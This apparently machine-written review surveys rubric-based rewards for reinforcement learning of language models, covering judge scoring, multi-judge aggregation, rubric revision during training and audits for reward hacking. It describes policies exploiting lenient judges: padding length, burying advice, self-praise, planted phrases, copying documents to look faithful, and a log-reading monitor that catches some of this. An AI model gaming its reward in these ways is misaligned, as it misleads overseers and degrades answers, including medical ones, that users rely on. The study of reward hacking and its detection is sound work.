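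Suppose the judge typically gives +10 or −10 on one criterion, but only +2 or −2 on two others. An answer that meets only the first criterion totals 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. An answer that meets only the other two totals −10 + 2 + 2 = −6, so it ranks lower despite meeting more criteria. Yes-or-no verdicts have a milder version of this problem. If the judge credits a criterion in 95% of the answers that meet it and 45% of those that don't, meeting it raises the average score by 0.5, compared with 1 under a perfect judge.

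When Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to the same gain, using the correct labels, the share of answer groups that a Mistral-7B judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on it.

Their alternative limits extreme scores. For each group of answers, a program splits all the scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. With limits of −3 and +3, the two answers above would total −1 and 1, and the one that meets more criteria would win. The method raised the share of perfect rankings to 77.2%. Training a small model with the limited scores as the reward raised its WritingBench score from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 when it was trained with the unlimited scores.

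However, Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets. Their method makes this sum more accurate, but a response can still make up for a missed decision by meeting easy criteria. They also did not train a policy on plain yes-or-no verdicts, which most rubric rewards use.

### Reading a rubric like an exam

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. Each criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. A small network predicts both from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and keeps learning as the policy changes. The model assumes that an answer of quality z meets the criterion with this probability:

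probability = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a = 1 and z = 1, the answer has an 84% chance of meeting a criterion of difficulty 0 and a 16% chance of meeting one of difficulty 2. The reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

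With Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each setting had only one training run. The method also assumes that all of a rubric's criteria measure one underlying quality, so a better answer is more likely to meet each one. That assumption is doubtful where training makes answers more complete but less concise.

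Other methods keep the sum but change its weights during training. *Focal Reward* (2026) gives less weight to criteria the policy already meets. *MetaRubric* shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing, using four levels of severity from "nice to have" to "contraindication" (something the answer must not recommend). The failed reweighting run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used fixed weights, so it doesn't rule these methods out. But if a policy has learned to bury its advice, a judge may still mark the criterion for that advice as met, and these methods would then give that criterion less weight.

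## 2025 and 2026: choosing judges and revising rubrics during training

If a judge gives credit for advice that the policy has buried, combining the judge's verdicts differently won't correct the mistake. A developer can instead change the judge, or rewrite the criteria as gaps in them appear during training.

The hacking study had compared a weak judge with a strong one. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with the same rubrics and settings each time. The judges used implicit aggregation, giving one overall rating per answer. The researchers then tested the medical policies on HealthBench's 3,931 English conversations. They used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers, although it was also one of the training judges, and later regraded most of them with GLM-5.3-Flash,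 which comes from a different model family:

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |

Swapping the training judge changed the score by up to 0.043, about half the best judge's gain over no training. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 look equally good as training judges when GPT-4o-mini grades the answers, but DeepSeek-V3.1 is clearly ahead when GLM-5.3-Flash grades them. Presumably the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini had partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

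Price is a poor guide to a judge's quality. Using GPT-4o as the judge for one short run cost $18.42 in fees, compared with about $1 for GPT-4o-mini, and the resulting policy was no better under either grader. Comparing candidate judges with people before training is more informative. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, using human verdicts on answers to 1,000 prompts. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.81 on general prompts and 0.77 on expert ones.

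### Why averaging two judges fell short

Although different judges did best on different kinds of conversation, Liu and colleagues' policy scored lower when they averaged the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.307) than when they used DeepSeek-V3.1 alone (0.338).

Averaging works well when the judges' errors are independent and go in both directions. These errors seem much more one-sided. In four later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases.

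One of the answers concerned a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override the refusal, but the answer said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Their average of about 3.5 could still place the answer above most of its group.

### Confidence and disagreement

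Liu and colleagues changed the average in two ways. The first gives more weight to a judge that is sure of its rating. When a judge writes a rating from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each digit, and some providers let developers see these probabilities. A program uses them to calculate an expected rating and a confidence:

expected rating = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

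The reward is the average of the expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5.

Suppose judge A assigns 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to 5, while judge B assigns 25% to 2, 50% to 3 and 25% to 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, with confidences of 0.92 and 0.67. The confidence-weighted average is 3.64, so the reward is 0.73. A plain average would give a reward of 0.71.

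The second change drops answers on which the judges disagree too much. In medicine, the limit was 30% of the distance from 1 to 5, or 1.2 points. The program replaces the reward of a dropped answer with the average of the others in its group, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Here is the answer above in a group of four, assuming that the judges are equally confident about the other three:

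| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Reward | Advantage if all are kept | Advantage with dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Second | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.60 | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Third | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.50 | −1.47 | −1.35 |
| Fourth | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 |

Without dropping, training would reinforce the fourth answer, even though one judge thinks it is poor.

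With both changes, training with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini together as judges produced a policy that scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the policy trained with the better of the two alone. GLM-5.3-Flash also scored the two-judge policy highest, at 0.355, so the overlap between training judge and grader doesn't explain the gain. In science, the two-judge policy scored 0.412 on GPQA-Diamond, not significantly higher than the 0.406 for the policy trained with the best single judge.

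It is less clear that the method itself caused the improvement. With this pair of judges, confidence weighting alone scored 0.330 and dropping alone scored 0.295, both worse than either judge by itself. The limit on disagreement also had a surprisingly large effect. On half of the benchmark, limits of 25%, 30% and 35% gave scores of 0.235, 0.365 and 0.337, and the policy trained with the 25% limit did worse than the untrained model.

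Liu and colleagues think strict limits remove too much of the training signal. Chance differences between training runs seem at least as likely an explanation. With the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, dropping just 2% of answers gave a lower score than dropping none. The researchers confirmed the best policy on the other half of the benchmark, where it scored 0.362. This shows that the policy is good, but not that a second run with the same limit would produce a similar one.

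Dropping answers that the judges disagree on also discards correct objections. In the bone marrow case, DeepSeek's objection was right, but with the answer dropped, training doesn't push the policy away from it. Liu and colleagues warn that the method could remove cases where only one judge notices a safety problem. When nearly all the disagreement comes from one lenient judge, using the lower rating might work better and would be easy to try.

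Using two judges together also can't correct a mistake that both make. On 132 conversations about emergencies, the policies trained with each of the five judges alone and with two of the pairs scored below the untrained model.

### Answers that grow to the limit

Liu and colleagues also measured length, on 1,000 conversations with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, or roughly 4,000 characters:

| Training judge | Average characters | Answers that reached the limit | Score |
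|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in the hacking study, so a judge that agrees well with people can still encourage very long answers. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.322 in the main test, which allowed answers eight times as long, so its score here is probably low mostly because its answers were cut off.

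The length penalty cut the average answer by more than half, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Some of that gain must come from answers finishing within the limit, but the shorter answers evidently kept most of the content the rubric requires. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, also kept answers short. It barely lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini's policy, but it lowered the score of the Gemini and DeepSeek pair from 0.330 to 0.295.

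Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, give no reward to answers to image questions that exceed the length limit. Where possible, they also replace the judge's verdict with a programmed check. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as the time on a clock, a model extracts the value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't shown the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. Compared with checking only the final answer, the full method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The approach suits image questions better than stories, which have few values to extract.

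### Why a fixed rubric goes stale

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it has. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a criterion worth nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that says it and adds an unneeded remark about solubility in acid.

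Training makes such gaps matter more. Once every answer in a group mentions limewater, that criterion no longer affects the advantages, and behavior the rubric ignores can become more common unchecked. Models also develop new habits that nobody thought to forbid, such as the self-praise that Rezaei and colleagues cite from earlier rubric training.

They also derive a limit on the damage, assuming that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria:

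error in the update ≤ sensitivity × total weight of the missing criteria

Sensitivity here is how much the policy's probabilities change when its internal numbers change. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. The formula doesn't account for the risk that the new criterion is wrong.

### New criteria from comparing answers

Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts with human-written criteria and adds to them at every training step:

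1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and an older version of it writes eight more.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares them in pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. The model merges duplicates, which usually leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge grades answers on the human and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

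Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,864 expert science and mathematics prompts and, separately, on 1,500 general ones. They tested the policies on new prompts using only human-written criteria. They also ran the general policies on AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two answers:

| Training reward | Expert criteria | General criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
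|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.6 | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Model-written criteria | 37.1 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human-written criteria | 39.2 | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written, plus new ones from single answers | 40.9 | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Human-written, plus new ones from comparisons | 41.5 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The last row uses the policy from just before the current update as the older version. Its gain of about two points on human criteria is the most convincing result, because that test used no model-written criteria. Comparing answers in pairs added at most 0.6 points over reading them one at a time. The larger gain on AlpacaEval, 8.6 points over human criteria alone, shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length.

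One published example shows how such additions can go wrong. A chemist has glyoxal in the lab and asks for an economical way to make a compound from it. The human-written rubric gives five points for using glyoxal as the starting material. A new criterion gives four points for using glyoxal unless there is a well-justified economic or safety reason not to. An answer that starts from something else can therefore earn credit that the expert wouldn't have given.

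The main objection to letting models revise a rubric is that the criteria can drift away from what the experts wanted. OnlineRubrics limits the drift by never removing or editing a human criterion, but the criteria it adds dilute the human ones. In the glyoxal example, the added criteria carry 43 of the 94 positive points, so the expert's criteria now account for little more than half.

### Criteria that follow a search

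For some questions, neither an expert nor a model can write a complete rubric in advance, because the facts have not been found yet. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with citations. For most questions, GPT-4.1 wrote the starting criteria from web search results. These criteria remained in use throughout training.

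At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's latest answers and search results. It writes positive criteria for strengths and newly found facts, and negative criteria for bad behaviors, such as copying passages word for word so that the citations look accurate.

To keep the list short, a program discards any new criterion on which all answers get the same score, then keeps the remaining ones whose scores have the largest standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.5 if two of four answers meet a criterion and 0.43 if one does. This selects criteria that GRPO can learn from, but not necessarily important ones. For example, the program would discard a new safety criterion that every answer fails.

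Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. Revising the criteria accounted for only a small part of this gain. In a separate comparison, it added at most 2 points over the starting criteria alone. Searching before writing the starting criteria raised the average from 55.6 to 56.7.

The method didn't need a stronger model to write and apply the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, did both jobs, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did them.

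The human check in this project comes mainly at the end, from benchmarks whose rubrics people wrote or verified. Good scores on these benchmarks are some reassurance that the criteria hadn't drifted far. However, Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward didn't always score best on the benchmarks. They suspect that the policy had partly learned its training judge's preferences.

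### Training the rubric writer

All the methods so far use an existing model to write new criteria. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train the rubric writer in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their system, Rubric-ARM, has two copies of Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other uses it to choose between two answers. Each training example includes a label for the preferred answer.

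The copies first learn from synthetic rubrics and judgments, then take turns:

1. The writer stays fixed while the judge trains. The judge earns a reward for choosing the preferred answer, plus a smaller check that it went through every criterion.
2. The judge stays fixed while the writer trains. The writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer.

A judge that is still unreliable gives the writer a noisy signal, and training the writer before the judge lowered average accuracy across ten tests from 74.8 to 72.4. An earlier system, which trained the two parts separately and without reinforcement learning, reached 70.1.

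In one test, judge models compared answers to the question of whether a thumb war is violent. One older judge preferred an answer about armed conflict, and another failed to choose. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the answer to address thumb wars, and its judge then chose correctly.

Xu and colleagues also used the system as a reward for training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The policy's average on tests of instruction following and general quality rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when another trained judge provided the reward. Its creative writing score was only slightly higher than that of *Rubrics as Rewards*, at 39.3 against 38.8.

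The preference labels limit drift, because a rubric that leads to the wrong choice earns no reward. But *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a label showing which answer won doesn't identify the criteria either answer met. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, a criterion asking for more detail can earn the same reward as one that captures why readers liked them. Human preferences would therefore constrain the rubrics less than human criteria would. Human influence is weaker still here, because the rubric writer started from synthetic rubrics.

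### Changing the wording but not the meaning

*MetaRubric* (October 2026) deals with drift most directly. Its starting point is that the judge often credits content that isn't in the answer. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 delete everything a particular criterion required from 1,000 answers that had earned credit. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82% of the cases it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%.

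Part of the remedy is a stricter reward. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. The answer's credit is the lowest of the three scores. Suppose a criterion requires asking where the patient lives, and an answer says only that guidelines vary by region. If the judge scores it 0.8, 0 and 0.6, the credit is 0.

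The other part is rewriting vague criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". On HealthBench, a revision is accepted only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to a set of reference verdicts by more than 0.02 on 20 other cases, and a reviewer confirms that it keeps the meaning of the physicians' original criterion. Weights can rise by at most a fifth, and a less serious criterion can't come to outweigh a more serious one of the same kind.

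These are sensible safeguards, but the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, judges the answers, proposes the revisions, supplies the reference verdicts and reviews the meaning. If it misinterprets what a physician meant, the same mistake can pass every check. Training changed 45% of the HealthBench criteria, and no physician had to approve the changes.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HealthBench Hard was 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 after *MetaRubric*. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the *MetaRubric* score by about 3 points, which suggests that the revisions helped. But Dr. GRPO, the variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, reached 13.3 with a fixed rubric. With the two other models tested, *MetaRubric* beat Dr. GRPO by 0.6 and 0.7 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so these differences could easily be chance.

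In a final experiment, the researchers trained a fresh policy on the finished rubric without revising it further. It scored 9.0, lower than ordinary GRPO. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters because each revision responds to the policy's mistakes at the time. That is plausible, but it also means that the rewritten criteria may be no better than the physicians' own as a general standard for medical answers.

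## How a reward is audited before, during and after training

*MetaRubric* had a single model check its own work. An audit instead compares the reward with something the judge did not produce, such as doctors' verdicts or the known answer to a question. Some of these comparisons are possible before training starts, and others only once the policy has begun to change.

### Before training: comparing the judge with doctors

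The usual first step is to have people grade a sample of answers and see how often the judge agrees with them. How much this agreement rate shows depends on how often people agree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on the benchmark's consensus criteria. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

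The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so two graders answering at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. Correcting the physicians' agreement for chance gives a kappa of a little under 0.4. A judge that always answered "met" would match a physician's verdict about as often as another physician does, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's own judge, has a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is roughly as close to the physicians as they are to each other.

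Little of the disagreement comes from some doctors being stricter than others. The grader's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers changed almost nothing. Doctors disagreed most about whether an answer asked for needed context (30.0%) and about emergency referrals (25.8%). The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the prompt lacked information or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing facts to prompts might therefore make doctors' labels somewhat more consistent.

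Disagreement between physicians probably accounts for about 60% of the variance in verdicts, given how often two physicians disagreed about the same case. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural, because about 82% of the variance remained unexplained. That figure overstates the problem because their model has no term for the answer itself, so the unexplained variance includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't.

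The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same verdicts defined both quality and disagreement. The pattern still matters for GRPO, because the answers in a group are often close in quality.

### What agreement with doctors can hide

The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 verdicts that physicians had already labelled. GPT-5 credited nearly 19 percentage points fewer criteria than the physicians did, while the largest open models credited more. Undeserved credit is the more dangerous error in training, so the most useful figure is how often the judge rejects criteria that physicians rejected.

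The choice of doctors also affects the result. *ClinConsensus* compared judges with two separate groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly more senior attending physicians:

| Judge | Macro-F1, mostly residents | Macro-F1, mostly attending physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, with strict instructions | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |

Switching from one group of doctors to the other changed GPT-5.1's score by 0.041, more than the average gap between the two judges. The small open model did at least as well as GPT-5.1 with both groups.

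Published agreement figures vary widely for similar reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found agreement with experts between 66% and 96%, with a median of 83%. In one of those studies, the judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51% of the time. The first measure is easier to meet because, when experts disagree, almost any verdict will match one of them.

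An average can also hide criteria that the judge grades poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking each criterion separately. It cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced human ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining the judges helped little. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of chatbot answers correctly 81% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the answers that were too long. With such a judge, a criterion against padding would rarely lower a padded answer's reward. The test had only 100 synthetic conversations, so the exact figure is uncertain.

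Human grades can improve a judge as well as test it. Rao and Callison-Burch put five human-graded examples in the judge's prompt, and its accuracy on chemistry exam answers rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

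The sample needs enough failures to be informative. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, physicians reviewing the criteria agreed on 93.7% of ratings, yet their kappa was close to zero because they approved nearly everything. The sample also needs more than one grader. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites an evaluation programme where two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, although graders' individual strictness hardly mattered in HealthBench.

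An accurate judge can still make a poor reward. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used four models that check claims against evidence as rewards for a medical question-answering system. They found that a checker's accuracy on separate test data did not determine whether the policy could learn from it, but the distribution of its outputs during training did. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same score, even if that score is correct.

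### Predicting which fault the policy will exploit

A judge can grade ordinary answers accurately and still accept nonsense. Lyu and colleagues audited seven judges that compare a mathematics answer with the correct one. The six judges they measured on a policy's genuine attempts had balanced accuracies of 93% to 99%. They then submitted 14 kinds of faulty answer, including a lone symbol, an opening phrase with nothing after it, and a bare claim to be correct.

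One judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of 471 problems and an empty opening phrase on 61%. Another accepted each of the 14 faults on at most 0.4% of problems. Size did not prevent these errors, since a 35-billion-parameter judge accepted a lone symbol on about 85% of problems, although it rejected nearly everything else.

Such an audit shows what a judge accepts, but the policy can exploit a fault only if it sometimes produces it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a fault's exposure, the number of rewarded faults to expect at each training step:

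exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the fault × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a fault that appears in 2% of answers and passes the judge 61% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1. A fault that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second fault as more dangerous, but the first should take priority because the policy will be rewarded for it more often.

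To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO in 36 main runs. The policy naturally produced these faults in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three runs without planted faults showed no exploitation. In the other 33 runs, the researchers first trained the policy on examples, about a quarter of which contained planted faults.

Exploitation followed in 12 runs, and the fault with the highest exposure came first in all of them. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted the right fault in 6 runs, and the fault's frequency under the policy alone predicted it in 2. The 12 runs began from only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs are more convincing because they used new starting policies, with faults in only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the researchers recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted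 the right fault in all six.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their main runs predicts that, at an exposure of 3.1, exploitation will begin at about step 87, with a 90% range from roughly 47 to 163. In the six later runs, exploitation began earlier than the central estimate but within the range.

When the researchers blocked the fault that had been exploited first in a run, this delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and it then began with a different fault. A developer should therefore repeat the audit after every fix. The method also predicts only the first fault to be exploited. In several runs, a second fault that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it.

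### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation began in 12 of the 21 main runs with planted faults on hard problems, and in none of the 12 on easy problems. The starting policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times.

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a fault becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than those other answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems, so a fault they accepted 61% of the time did far better than an honest attempt. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67% of all answers, so the same fault gave no advantage.

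Each accepted fault also gets a larger reward on hard problems. In a group of eight, the advantage of an accepted answer is:

advantage = √(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

Here q is the share of the group that the judge accepts, and the standard deviation uses one less than the group size as its divisor. The advantage is about 1.8 when q is 0.21 and about 0.7 when q is 0.64. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause, but the difference in outcomes is large and the arithmetic predicts it.

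All this evidence comes from one small policy, mathematics problems with known answers, and deliberately planted faults. Whether exposure works in medicine or writing is untested. Rubric rewards are usually scores on a scale rather than pass-or-fail, and the faults are harder to recognise than a single symbol. To measure how often a judge wrongly credits "ask your doctor" as a warning about a specific risk, a developer would first need people to label such cases. If the result about hard problems carries over, it is a concern, because the policy has most to learn from the prompts it answers badly.

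### During training: searching the logs

Once training starts, a reference panel can check the judge's new verdicts, and the stopping signal can show when the policy has stopped learning what the rubric requires. Neither identifies the habit the policy is picking up. Wang and colleagues built an agent to identify such habits and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a planted bias had led to hacking.

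The agent is a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It sees each prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but not how much of the score came from the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which habit has spread, writes programs to count it, and then narrows down when it began. For comparison, the same model also served as a fixed monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged every step on its own:

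| Prompts and planted bias | Start of hacking (step) | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, a particular layout | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

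The agent's average error was 20 steps, and most of that came from the layout run, where the habit spread so slowly that any single starting step is somewhat arbitrary. The fixed monitor missed all three medical runs. A friendly closing phrase becomes suspicious only when it appears in many answers. Showing the monitor the scores as well did not help it find the hacking it had missed.

The general-purpose coding agent Claude Code also detected hacking in every run but dated it less accurately. Its total error was 198 to 420 steps, depending on the underlying model, compared with 120 for the specialised agent. The specialised agent cost only about five cents per run, so this check is affordable.

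Knowing when the hacking started lets the developer choose which saved version of the policy to return to. People can follow the same method by hand, finding a suspicious habit, counting it at widely spaced steps, and reading more closely where the count rises. Reading only the newest answers isn't enough. In one development test, a version of the agent that compared mainly the first and last steps recognised the hacking but put its start at step 631 instead of 116.

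Every run contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms in healthy runs. The agent also worked on finished logs, where it could see what each habit eventually became. An agent monitoring a live run would have less evidence and might detect hacking later. Planted phrases are fairly easy to count, whereas a false medical claim in ordinary prose may contain no repeated wording to find.

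### After training: tests the judge can't influence

*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) studied systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. Judges often score these answers for faithfulness, meaning whether the documents support their claims. Nagori trained policies on easily computed measures of word overlap as proxies for the judges' criteria, and the policies learned to copy the documents.

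On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, policies trained with the system's own trainer averaged an accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. A judge without a reference answer would still rate the copied text as highly faithful. This rating would be correct in a narrow sense, because the document does support sentences copied from it.

Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself, so a reader might have found the right answer in some of the copied text. But across 12 retrained policies, those that copied more were less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). When a policy stated its answer before copying, it stayed accurate and the copied text was only clutter.

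The study also found that RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used automatic measure, gave no score to 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers. Its average therefore left out many of the answers that most needed checking. The copying rate was also higher when Nagori added a penalty for bad formatting, a common defence against reward hacking. It was 99% with the penalty, compared with 27% when the training used only text cleaning.

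Even with a real faithfulness checker as the reward, training can teach a model to copy its source documents. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the checker marked the model's own sentences as unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as copied ones. Copying was therefore the safest way to earn reward, and after GRPO training, Qwen3.5-9B nearly stopped writing sentences of its own. The researchers then gave credit only for sentences that were not copied, added something to the question and had support in the documents. This cut the error rate by a median of 38% according to an independent judge, and human annotators confirmed the drop. The model also wrote 46% more supported sentences of its own.

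A test with known answers is therefore worth running even when it covers only part of the task. PubMedQA doesn't measure whether an answer is clear or kind to a worried patient, but a model can't raise its PubMedQA score by copying or flattery. Fiction has no such test, so readers have to do the final check.

### An order for the checks

No study has tested all these checks together. The following order puts the ones that can prevent a bad run first:

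| Step | Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before training | At least two experts grade a sample, and the developer compares the judge with them on each criterion | A lenient judge, or criteria on which experts disagree | Errors on the new kinds of answers that training will produce |
| 2. Before training | The developer edits answers and watches the reward, as in the edit test | Points for padding, or too small a loss for deleting key advice | Tricks that nobody thought to try |
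| 3. Before training | The developer samples about 4,000 answers from the starting policy and calculates the exposure of each known fault | The known fault that the policy will probably exploit first | Unknown faults, and faults that take over later |
| 4. During training | A reference panel grades saved answers with the same rubric | Undeserved credit from the training judge | Mistakes the panel shares, and anything the rubric leaves out |
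| 5. During training | The developer tracks the stopping signal | A policy that no longer learns what the rubric requires | Whether the rubric is any good |
| 6. During training | An agent or a person searches the logs for spreading habits | A visible habit and roughly when it began | False claims that follow no visible pattern |
| 7. After training | The developer runs held-out criteria and tests with known answers | Missed decisions and lost accuracy | Faults outside what those tests cover |
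| 8. After training | Experts or readers make rubric-free comparisons between trained and untrained answers | A decline that no criterion anticipated | Errors the graders can't recognise, and rare ones |

If a developer can run only one human check, the one after training is probably the best choice. In the Scale AI study, grading without a rubric showed that medical answers had become worse even under the strong judge. The check has to cover enough answers to detect the harm in question. If experts find no dangerous error in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
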